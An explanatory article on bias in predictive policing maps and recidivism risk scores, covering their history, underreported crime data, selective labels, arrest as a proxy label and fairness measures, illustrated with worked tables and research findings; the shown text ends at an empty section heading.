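# Bias in Predictive Policing and Recidivism Scoring: Data, Labels, Model Choices, Fairness Measures and Remedies

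## What the tools predict and what "bias" means

Police forces, courts, prisons and probation services use statistical models to estimate where crime will happen and who will be involved in it. Analysts build these models from records of past crimes, arrests and convictions. The models produce maps, ranked lists or scores, which officials consult before sending out patrols, setting bail or granting parole. Defenders point out that officials have always made these forecasts in their heads, where nobody can check them. Critics answer that police records reflect what the police did as well as what offenders did, and that a model fitted to those records will repeat any unfairness in them.

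Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime will be recorded so that commanders can direct patrols there. The legal scholar Andrew Ferguson described one early product at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). It used the type, place and time of past incidents, along with calls for service, to map 500-by-500-foot boxes where a particular crime looked more likely than usual. Officers then patrolled the boxes or parked a car there. Early efforts dealt with burglary and theft; robbery, assault and gun crime came later. Ferguson knew of no force that used such software against fraud or other white-collar crime, so "crime" on these maps covers less than it does in law.

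Person-based prediction ranks individuals by their estimated chance of committing or suffering crime, and police use the ranking to decide whom to visit, watch or stop. The scoring can be very simple. The National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) describes the formula used in Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police programme, as recounted by the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork on it. A person got five points each for having a violent crime on their record, a documented gang tie or an earlier arrest with a handgun, and five for being on parole or probation. The list came out too long to be useful, so the department added one point for every police contact. Chicago's Strategic Subject List relied on regression, a standard statistical method for weighting factors, and on the finding that people arrested alongside an eventual homicide victim were more likely to become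 victims themselves. John Hollywood, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, considered it more a list of potential victims than of potential shooters, though the public believed the opposite.

Police use place-based tools far more than person-based ones. Amnesty International UK, which campaigns for a ban on both, reported in 2025 that at least 33 UK forces had used some kind of prediction tool. Of these, 32 had used one for places and 11 for individuals. In the United States, nearly 70% of departments employ fewer than 25 officers. Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police told a workshop that the well-known person-based programmes come from large, well-funded departments and may not be typical.

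A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, be rearrested or miss court. Judges consult it for bail and sentencing, parole boards for release, prisons for placement, and probation services for deciding how closely to supervise someone. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 US counties use these scores for bail and pretrial detention, and at least 27 states use them for sentencing. Most of the scores concern recidivism, which means reoffending after an earlier arrest, conviction or release. Builders usually measure it by a new arrest, conviction or imprisonment within a set period.

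Hollywood suggested that court scores alarm people less than police lists because courts have to decide about bail and sentences anyway, and can present a score as a chance of lighter treatment. That seems right where the judge would otherwise have been strict, but a high score can only harm a defendant whom the judge would have released without one.

### From parole tables to patrol maps

Statistical scoring of offenders began with parole. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess analysed the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He compared them on 21 factors, such as type of offence and work record, and gave each man one point for every characteristic that went with a lower-than-average rate of parole violation. When he grouped the men by score, the violation rate fell steadily as scores rose. The Prindle Institute's *An Algorithm Locked Me Up* quotes his warning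 that the prediction "would not be absolute in any given case". It held for large numbers of men with similar scores, and the same is true of every tool since.

Illinois began using the method in 1933, and no other state followed until the 1960s. Such tools became common in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment*, and 26 states relied on them for parole by the 2000s.

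Stevenson and Cox trace the early tables to eugenic criminology, the belief that crime comes mainly from people with inborn defects. Burgess, who belonged to the American Eugenics Society, tabulated race, nationality, "mental age" and "social types" such as the hobo and the ne'er-do-well. In a version by his assistant Clark Tibbitts, being Black counted as an unfavourable mark. But Burgess also gave much weight to neighbourhood and circumstance, so the link to eugenics is less simple than the paper's title suggests. Stevenson and Cox don't think this history settles the question about today's tools, and they grant that scores need not be worse than a judge's intuition. Today's tools leave race out, though many of their inputs correlate with it.

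The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, the most disputed of the modern scores, in the late 1990s. COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, made the tool widely known. It reported that the tool's errors differed between Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts used the scores in setting bond. Northpointe rejected the analysis.

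Predictive policing grew out of crime mapping. Recorded crime clusters in small areas, which analysts call hot spots, and desktop mapping software made these easy to plot in the 1990s. RAND's 2013 guide *Predictive Policing* dates the first hands-on federal training programme for police analysts to the mid-1990s. A hot-spot map shows where crime has been recorded, and a commander who uses it to assign patrols assumes that the pattern will last. In 2008 the Los Angeles police chief William Bratton began promoting a more ambitious approach, predictive policing, and a federal symposium on it met in the city the next year.

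PredPol made the phrase "predictive policing" famous. It grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, and police in Santa Cruz were using it by 2011. Its method came from the study of earthquakes. A burglary raises the risk of another one nearby for a short time, much as a tremor raises the risk of aftershocks. According to RAND, the software once sent officers to a parking garage because of recent car burglaries there, but news reports treated the arrest of two suspects at the garage as if the software had foreseen the crime. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published by the R Street Institute in July 2026, describes predictive policing at its most disciplined as a natural extension of hot-spot policing, which has much stronger evidence behind it.

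PredPol delivered 5.9 million predictions to 38 US agencies between February 2018 and January 2021, according to Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*, reportedly sold part of its operations to SoundThinking in 2023. Although the term "predictive policing" has gone out of fashion, *Fighting Pre-Crime* (2026) finds that police from Argentina to Germany still buy such systems. In September 2026 a post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a finding by the news outlet 404 Media that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and passing the results to local police, who then pulled over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

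### One record, from conduct to decision

Much of the argument about bias in these tools is about where it enters. In an invented example, a 20-year-old man who was released from jail fourteen months ago breaks into a parked car and takes a bag.

Conduct such as theft enters police records only if the victim reports it or an officer comes across it. Some victims do not trust the police enough to call, and officers discover more incidents on streets they patrol heavily. If the recorded cases do not represent all cases, the data have sampling bias.

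The label is the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict. Suppose a company is using the man's history, among others, to build a risk score. His row in the data reads "rearrested within two years" if police arrest him and "not rearrested" if they never find him, although he did the same thing in both cases. Arrest is a proxy here, a measured stand-in for reoffending. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that pretrial scores commonly depend on this substitution. It produces label bias where police arrest members of one group more readily than members of another for the same conduct. If a judge had kept the man in jail all along, nobody could know whether he would have reoffended outside, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

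The builders then choose the input variables, such as age, earlier arrests, employment and perhaps address. Earlier arrests introduce the faults of police records a second time, and a postcode may act as a proxy for race. Leaving such variables out can make predictions less accurate. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that one of his algorithms predicted victimisation more accurately with race included. His team left race off by default, and he knew of no user who had switched it on. The team excluded arrest data altogether.

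Fitting is the step in which software finds the weights that best reproduce the labels in past data. This step can go wrong because the data are old, someone makes a mistake, or the formula fits the largest group well but a smaller one badly.

A fitted model gives a person a risk score, but someone still has to set the threshold above which a score counts as "high risk". Setting it requires a judgement about how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) recommends separating the two tasks, so that the tool estimates risk and policymakers decide what to do about it. Most of the dispute over fairness measures concerns the second task, because the mistakes each group suffers depend on the threshold.

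The last stage is the human decision. A judge may follow the score, ignore it, or follow it only for some defendants. Police have even wider discretion. In Chicago, some officers told everyone on the list that they were on it, while others stopped listed people when they saw them on the street. These decisions create new records. Under LASER's formula, a stop added a point, which raised the person's rank and made another stop more likely. This is a feedback loop: predictions change where police look, which changes the data used for the next predictions.

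### Three meanings of "bias"

People who argue about these tools often use "bias" for different complaints. To a statistician, bias is systematic error, meaning that estimates miss the truth in a consistent direction. In much public debate, it means unequal outcomes between groups, such as a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants getting a high score. It can also mean wrongful discrimination, which is treating someone worse on grounds that law or morality rules out.

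Each can occur without the others. Imagine a county that scores defendants on their chance of missing court.

- The builders used data from a year with a long bus strike. The scores overstate everyone's risk by the same amount, and since all groups miss court equally often, all get the same share of high scores. There is statistical error and nothing else.
- With better data the scores are accurate, and it turns out that defendants who live far from the courthouse miss more hearings. More of them get a high score, to which the court responds with a free taxi. Outcomes differ between groups, but few people would call that wrong.
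- The scores are accurate and the groups have equal risk. One judge jails Black defendants whom she would release if they were white, and a colleague does the reverse. The county's totals come out even, yet both judges discriminate.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* makes a related distinction between "statistical bias" and "societal bias". Statistical bias comes from unrepresentative samples and mismeasurement, so better data can reduce it. Societal bias remains even when the data are representative and accurate, because those data describe social conditions that the decision-maker has reason to object to. One practice may cause both, as when racist policing makes arrests a worse measure of crime for one group than for another.

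### The measures, from one table

Suppose a tool rates 200 people and researchers check two years later who has been rearrested. The figures are invented.

| | Rated high risk | Rated low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Not rearrested | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

- The base rate is the share of the whole group that had the outcome: 80 of 200, or 40%.
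- The false positive rate is the share rated high risk among people who did not have the outcome: 36 of 120, or 30%.
- The false negative rate is the share rated low risk among people who did have it: 16 of 80, or 20%.
- The positive predictive value is the share who had the outcome among people rated high risk: 64 of 100, or 64%.

Two of these figures count the same 36 wrongly flagged people, who are 30% of everyone not rearrested and 36% of everyone rated high risk. The first figure matters to a defendant who knows he will not reoffend, and the second matters to a judge looking at a high rating. Lowering the threshold for a high rating would make the tool miss fewer of the people who are later rearrested, but it would also wrongly flag more of the rest.

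AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a tool ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. The table gives 80 × 120 = 9,600 such pairs. In 64 × 84 = 5,376 of them, the rearrested person has the higher rating. In another 3,648, both people have the same rating, and these count as 1,824. The AUC is (5,376 + 1,824) ÷ 9,600 = 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Because AUC depends only on order, a tool that gave everyone twice their true risk would have the same AUC as one that gave the correct risk.

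## Missing data: crimes never recorded and outcomes never seen

The number of crimes in a police database equals the number that took place multiplied by the share that was recorded. Analysts seldom know that share, so they can't work out the true number from the recorded one. A patrol map depends only on how places compare, so unrecorded crimes distort it mainly when the share recorded differs from place to place.

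If two districts have 1,000 crimes each, and police record 60% of them in the first and 30% in the second, the database will hold 600 crimes for the first and 300 for the second. A model fitted to those figures will rate the first district as twice as dangerous, and a commander who divides 90 patrols in proportion will send 60 of them there. The second district would look safer until it had 2,000 crimes, twice as many as the first. Collecting more data doesn't correct this sampling bias, since ten years of records at these rates would show the same false ratio.

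Police records mix reported incidents, which come from the public, with discovered incidents, which officers come across themselves. An incident that officers don't discover enters the records only if someone reports it and an officer then records it as a crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where middle-class residents tended to report incidents and police tended to record them. Police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report incidents. Outsiders can almost never get separate figures for reporting and recording, so researchers usually combine them into a single rate.

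### Crimes that police find for themselves

Records of drug offences depend heavily on police discovery, because the people involved rarely have a reason to call the police. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac used drug offences to test how far records can differ from conduct. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, which is a simulated set of residents with the city's demographic make-up. This gave them an estimated number of drug users for every square on a grid of the city.

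In the 2010 police data, drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, but estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland and mostly followed population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Patrols that followed it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across races. They would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately. This result doesn't require any officer to be prejudiced. Lum was looking for statistical bias in the data rather than prejudice, according to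 Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, Lum also argued that the system would have failed at its own job, because officers would have returned to the places they already patrolled and learned nothing new about drug use elsewhere.

In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac dropped the assumption that extra patrols do not change how much crime gets recorded. They added 20% to the recorded crimes in every square the algorithm flagged, as if officers who spent more time there found more, and fed the enlarged records into the following days' forecasts. This feedback loop, which started from an already skewed sample, steadily widened the gap in predicted crime between the targeted squares and the rest, compared with a run on the original data.

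In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered several objections to the study. One was that it used arrests, while PredPol trains on crime reports. Lum replied that the article had simplified its language for a general audience. According to Lum, the Oakland data included all recorded drug incidents, even reports that led to no arrest, and was therefore very similar to the data PredPol uses.

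Another objection was that the baseline places drug crime where users live, although people also use drugs away from home. Lum answered that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs, and that about 65% of the Oakland incidents were for possession rather than dealing. This is only a partial answer, because police record possession where they catch someone, which may not be the neighbourhood where that person lives. Some of the gap between the maps could therefore exist even if policing were even, though this seems unlikely to explain a factor of 200. Lum's stronger point was that the simulation of extra discovered crime does not depend on the baseline.

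Critics also noted that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum agreed, and explained that drug use was chosen because health surveys offer an independent check, which most crimes lack. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, noted that the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions. The study is best read as showing what such a formula does with badly skewed records.

The skew need not run against minority neighbourhoods. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated predictive policing in Baltimore using all crime records from 2018 and 2019. With both PredPol's method and a simpler one that smooths past crimes into a density map, the forecasts shifted over time towards giving white neighbourhoods the higher average share of officers. The direction of the skew therefore depends on the city and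 on which crimes the data cover, and drug records are probably among the worst cases.

### Crimes that victims have to report

PredPol defended its software by saying it used no data on drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. Azavea, which made a rival product called HunchLab, likewise said its crime data came from victims. Relying on reported incidents would solve the problem if its only source were crimes that officers discover themselves.

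Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova tested this idea with a simulation of Bogotá in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021). They chose the city because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and, unusually, had published results for each of 19 districts. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of those victims had told the police.

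Such differences can distort comparisons between districts. The survey rates imply about 141,500 victims in Kennedy and 90,400 in Usaquén, so Kennedy had 1.6 times as many. But about 39,600 of Kennedy's victims would have gone to the police, against 11,700 of Usaquén's, so Kennedy would appear to have 3.4 times as many victims if only those who went to the police were counted.

The simulation generated six years of crimes using the same kind of earthquake-style model as PredPol. Akpinar and her co-authors removed crimes at random until each district's rate matched its victimisation rate in survey data, and called the remainder the true crime. They then kept a random share of the true crimes in each district, equal to its reporting rate, to get the crimes that police would know about. They fitted one model to all the true crimes and another to the reported ones. For each of 189 test days,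 each model picked as hot spots the 50 one-square-kilometre grid cells with the highest forecasts. The researchers repeated the whole process 50 times.

The model fitted to all crimes gave every district about the right number of hot spots. The model fitted to reported crimes gave Usaquén only 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had, and gave Kennedy 126.1%. Another way to see the distortion is to ask how much true crime a cell needed before the model picked it:

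| District | Residents victimised in half a year | Victims who told the police | True crimes per day a cell needed to be picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

The simulation shrank the population by a factor of 40 to save computing time, so only the ratios in the last column are meaningful. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to get the same attention.

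The simulation favored the software because the forecasting model had nearly the same form as the model that generated the crimes. The errors therefore came almost entirely from unequal reporting. A much simpler model, which averages each cell's recent crime counts, made the same kind of errors. However, the simulation contained no patrols, so it could not show whether police presence deters crime or changes people's willingness to report it.

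One correction is to divide each forecast by the local reporting rate. In the two-district example, 600 ÷ 0.6 and 300 ÷ 0.3 both give back 1,000. When Akpinar and colleagues tried this for Bogotá, it brought the number of hot spots per district much closer to the truth, but it often picked the wrong cells. Dividing by a district's rate raises every cell in the district by the same factor, whereas the crimes missing from the records are spread unevenly among the cells by chance. Correcting that would take a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas. Victim surveys also usually record where people live, which may not be where the crime happened. Few cities have reporting rates even for districts. The US survey of crime victims covers about 95,000 households but provides rates only for the nation and for urban, suburban and rural areas.

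Inputs to other kinds of risk model can go missing in the same uneven way. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) found in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* that this usually widened disparities between groups in real data. They also found that standard statistical methods for missing data typically failed to fix the problem, but that methods they designed for it had some success.

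Underreporting can deprive an area of police protection, but in Bogotá it did not simply follow poverty. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, had a low reporting rate of 17%, but Usaquén, one of the wealthiest districts, had the lowest. The districts with too many predicted hot spots ranged from middle class to working class. American research is mixed too. One study found that Black victims of assaults by Black offenders had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, at 44%. In Milwaukee, calls to the police fell after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man, and they fell most in Black neighbourhoods. A police force that wanted to correct its data would have to measure reporting locally and keep measuring it.

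### Records that officers alter or invent

Some police forces have not honestly recorded even the crimes they knew about. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) extended the data-mining term "dirty data" to include records produced by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing. In New York, police left out real crimes and invented others. More than a hundred retired officers ranked captain or above told researchers that pressure to lower crime figures had led some commanders to manipulate them. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. Some officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. As a result, the records understated serious crime and overstated street crime. Dividing by a recording rate cannot correct such records, because some of the crimes in them never happened.

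Richardson and colleagues looked for places that had used or developed predictive tools while under government investigation or court supervision for police misconduct. They found thirteen, and in nine of them, records from the period of misconduct had been available to the predictive system. They judged that such records had gone directly into Chicago's tool, and that there was an extremely high risk of the same in New Orleans. Authorities in Maricopa County, Arizona, had disclosed too little about their systems for anyone to tell whether this had happened there.

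This evidence shows that tainted records could reach the software, and in Chicago that they did, but nobody reran the forecasts without those records to see what changed. A simulation by Jeffrey Brantingham, a researcher affiliated with PredPol, comes closer to measuring the effect, and its result is more reassuring. As Semsar and colleagues describe it, Brantingham imitated "downgrading", in which an officer records an incident as something less serious, by deleting 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the crimes from a real dataset. He imitated "upgrading", the reverse, by adding crimes in the same proportions. He then refitted the forecasting model and checked whether its parameters had moved by more than one standard deviation, a common threshold for a change too large to dismiss as noise. Upgrading had a noticeable effect at 10%, while downgrading had one only when it was substantial.

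Brantingham concluded that researchers should try to detect and correct bias in police data rather than reject the data outright. Richardson and colleagues cite this as an example of misplaced confidence, because records can be manipulated in several ways at once and software may be unable to tell good entries from bad.

The simulation suggests that a few officers misclassifying a few incidents will not ruin a forecast, but it covers much smaller distortions than the ones above. If Usaquén's crimes had been reported at Kennedy's rate, it would have had more than twice as many on file. By that standard, over half were missing, far more than the 20% maximum that Brantingham tested. He also measured how much the model's parameters changed, but residents would care about where the patrols went. A parameter that describes the whole city could stay fairly steady while hot spots shifted from one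 district to another.

### Outcomes that detention hides

The data used to build risk scores have a different gap, called the selective labels problem. A court knows which released defendants missed a hearing, but defendants held in jail had no chance to miss one, so judges' decisions determine which outcomes are missing.

Suppose 200 defendants have the same charge and the same criminal record. A judge releases the 100 who have a relative in court to vouch for them, and 20 of those miss a hearing. A model trained on those outcomes, without data on relatives, will estimate a 20% risk for everyone with that charge and record. If 50 of the 100 jailed defendants would have missed a hearing, the right figure is 70 out of 200, or 35%. The missing outcomes also make it hard to find out whether a model would do better than the judge, because there is no outcome to check when the model recommends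 releasing someone the judge jailed.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) worked around part of the missing-data problem using records of 758,027 defendants who faced a bail decision in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the team trained a model to predict that risk from age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

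Perhaps the judges knew the risk and tolerated it. To find out, the researchers used the fact that defendants get whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges in the same courthouse see much the same mix of people. They sorted judges into five groups by leniency. Outcomes were known for everyone the most lenient group had released, so the researchers could simulate jailing more of these defendants, starting with those predicted to be riskiest, and count how many missed hearings this would have prevented. The stricter judges had in effect also jailed more people from a similar mix of defendants, but had chosen them using their own judgement.

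The stricter judges did much worse than the model at choosing which additional defendants to jail. Compared with the most lenient group, they jailed a further 13.0% of all defendants and cut failures to appear by 18.7%. If they had followed the model's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only a further 6.3%, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing the same number. The second most lenient group could have made all its additional detentions among the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but made only a third of them there.

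These figures rest on outcomes that really occurred, plus the assumption that caseloads were alike. The study's more famous figures come from letting the model decide every case, which would mean freeing some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants who looked similar in the data. They estimated that the model could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% with no more jailing, or cut jailing by 41.8% with no more failures to appear, while also lowering the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. These estimates would be too high if judges had spotted warning signs that never reached the file, like the missing relatives in the example. The results were broadly similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden information, so at least some of the gain is probably real, but the exact percentages are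 less certain.

Missing outcomes also make discrimination harder to measure. In New York, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Some of that gap might reflect real differences in risk, but nobody observes how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) wanted to compare white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way, counting both missed hearings and new arrests as misconduct.

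If a judge were randomly assigned cases and released every defendant, the misconduct rate among them would be the true average for all defendants. No judge does this, but some in New York release 85% or more. The researchers therefore plotted the misconduct rate among released defendants against each judge's release rate, separately by race, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

With those averages, researchers can compare how often a judge releases Black and white defendants who would have behaved alike if freed. In an invented example, a judge releases 70 of 100 Black defendants, and 20 of the 70 commit misconduct. If the extended trend puts average risk for Black defendants at 40%, then 40 of the 100 would have committed misconduct if freed. She released 20 of those 40 (50%) and 50 of the 60 who would not have committed misconduct (83%). Suppose she also releases 80 of 100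 white defendants, 18 of whom commit misconduct, and the average risk for white defendants is 30%. Then she released 18 of the 30 who would have committed misconduct (60%) and 62 of the 70 who would not (89%). She favoured white defendants both among those who would have committed misconduct and among those who would not.

By the most conservative of the real estimates, 4.2 of the 6.8 points (62%) remained after this adjustment, and the other 2.6 came from differences in risk. Arnold and colleagues found such a disparity for 87% of judges. Their method depends on the trend continuing in the same way up to a release rate of 100%, which nobody can observe, though several ways of extending it gave similar answers. The more familiar approach of comparing defendants with similar charges and criminal records shrinks the 4.2 points by 0.7, but it may hide discrimination, because unfair policing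 or prosecution can give a defendant a longer record.

The same researchers then turned from judges to algorithms. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, built a conventional risk score from 12 inputs, fitted only to released defendants. It rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher (8%) than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Race was not an input. For a score that adds up weighted inputs, the gap equals

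gap = Σ (weight on the input × difference in the input between equally risky Black and white defendants).

Nearly all of the score's inputs raised Black defendants' scores relative to those of white defendants who posed the same risk. For example, Black defendants were more likely than these white defendants to have an earlier felony conviction, which added to the score.

The researchers removed the gap by subtracting from each input the part that differed by race among equally risky people. They then fitted a new score, using the lenient-judge method to cover all defendants instead of only the released ones. The new score had no racial gap of this kind, and its average squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional score's.

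They call this a rare "free lunch", but the two benefits had separate causes. Correcting for the missing outcomes alone improved accuracy by about 12.5%, which accounted for the whole gain, and hardly changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs closed the gap but slightly reduced accuracy. A court that corrected only for its missing data would have had a more accurate score that was about as unfair by this measure.

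Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that American law may treat the adjustment as discrimination because it explicitly uses each defendant's race, even when the purpose is to remove a disparity. Their main outcome counts new arrests as well as missed hearings, so a defendant whom police watch more closely could look riskier than he is. They got similar results when they counted only missed hearings.

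## Faulty labels: arrest as a stand-in for crime

Most risk scores estimate the chance of a new arrest rather than a new crime. If police caught the same share of reoffenders in every group, the scores would understate the risk of reoffending but still rank people correctly. Label bias can make the ranking wrong because police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another.

Suppose courts release 1,000 people in each of two districts, Northside and Southside, and 400 from each district reoffend within two years. Police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in Northside and 40% in Southside.

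| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 400 | 400 |
| Reoffended and rearrested | 240 | 160 |
| Reoffended but never caught | 160 | 240 |
| Rate of "reoffending" in the data | 24% | 16% |

A model that gives everyone in Northside a 24% risk and everyone in Southside a 16% risk fits these labels perfectly. It is also calibrated, meaning that in each group the share of people with the recorded outcome matches the stated risk. But it rates people in Northside as 1.5 times as risky as people in Southside, although both groups reoffend equally often, and no test against the arrest data could reveal the mistake. Label bias can also hide a real difference. If 600 people in Southside had reoffended and police had still caught 40% of them, the recorded rate would be 24% in both districts.

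Faulty labels also distort the usual counts of a tool's errors. Of the 840 Southside people with no new arrest, 240 (29%) did reoffend, compared with 160 of 760 (21%) in Northside. If the tool had rated these reoffenders high risk, an evaluator would count those correct ratings as false positives. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if labelling mistakes are more common in one group, a model can have equal error rates on the recorded labels but unequal ones on the true outcomes.

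Arrest is a more accurate label for people who offend often. If each offence independently carries a 20% chance of arrest, someone who commits five offences has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of at least one new arrest.

Label bias also undermines the common advice to give a model as much information as possible. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. As an invented example, suppose each has four arrests, and police make an arrest for half of all offences in the heavily policed area and a fifth in the other. The first person has then committed about 8 offences and the second about 20. Past conduct only partly predicts future conduct, so suppose they go on to commit 3 and 5 offences. The first can then expect 1.5 arrests and the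 second 1. A model that knows where they live will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, who commits fewer crimes. A model without their addresses would rate them equally, which still misjudges their relative risk of offending, but by less.

Their general rule is to leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the true one, or the reverse. The rule is hard to apply because nobody observes the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate reoffending even when they used real records of 25,918 felony arrests in a US county. Builders therefore can't apply the rule from the data alone and also need an argument about how police work in the area.

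### Is violent arrest a clean label?

Some researchers who accept all this prefer to train or test scores only on arrests for violent crime. Officers have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for violence than for drugs or traffic offences. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence also roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders in surveys.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined this defence using incident records that police send to the FBI. These records list offences known to the police whether or not an arrest followed, and usually describe the offender, the victim and the circumstances. The researchers took the years 2007 to 2016 from 16 states that submitted all their crime data in this form. They kept violent incidents with one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white, which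 left nearly 3.5 million, about three quarters of them simple assaults. They then worked out how often each kind of incident led to an arrest:

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the gap comes from where the offences happened. In Tennessee, police arrested white offenders for simple assault 20 percentage points more often than Black offenders. But Memphis, where 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with white offenders. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's figures, as its arrest rate was 20%, compared with 43%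 in the rest of the state. Across the 16 states, the average gap for simple assault was only 6 points.

The team also fitted a regression for each offence to see whether race still mattered among incidents with similar circumstances. For robbery, the odds of arrest were about 27% higher when the offender was white. The difference was close to zero for both kinds of assault and not statistically significant for rape and murder. They then refitted the models on differently weighted samples to check whether a single figure could summarise the association between race and arrest. A single figure was a poor summary because the association varied with the victim's race. When the victim was white, white offenders were typically more likely to be arrested, but this pattern weakened or reversed when the victim was Black.

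These figures don't show that police treat Black suspects leniently. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may not help them find the offender. Police forces may also differ in how they record crimes or in when the law requires them to make an arrest. The data can't separate these explanations. The records also list most Hispanic people as white, and some forces may leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest.

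Crimes that never reached the police are missing as well. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for this. They used the national survey of crime victims to estimate how likely each kind of incident was to come to police attention, given details such as injury, weapon and the victim's relationship to the offender, and scaled up the police records accordingly. They estimated that 21% of violent offences by white offenders and 17% of those by Black offenders ended in arrest. The standard errors were 7 and 5 points, so the two rates may well be the same. After adjusting for circumstances, they found a racial gap near zero for every offence except robbery, for which white offenders still faced higher odds of arrest. The adjusted figures exclude murder because its victims can't be surveyed.

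The evidence on violence gives some support to using violent arrest as a label, at least on average racial bias. But a label with no average racial bias can still be badly uneven between places and offences. A score trained on Tennessee's arrests would rate people with profiles common in Memphis as lower risk than people with profiles common in Nashville, when much of the difference may lie in how often police make an arrest. By the 2023 estimates, about 5% of sex offences ended in arrest, compared with 25% to 34% of aggravated assaults. A score for "any violent arrest" would therefore tend to rate a likely sex offender as lower risk than an equally likely assailant.

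Critics often claim the opposite, that arrest data overstate Black offending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that rearrest data magnify racial disparities and do not reflect actual risk. The argument is strong for drug offences, as the Oakland simulation suggested. For robbery and assault in the 16 states, arrests would, if anything, understate Black offending relative to white offending. Many scores combine all new arrests, so the direction of the bias depends on the mix of offences, and most arrests are for minor ones.

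### How many hidden reoffenders would change the verdict?

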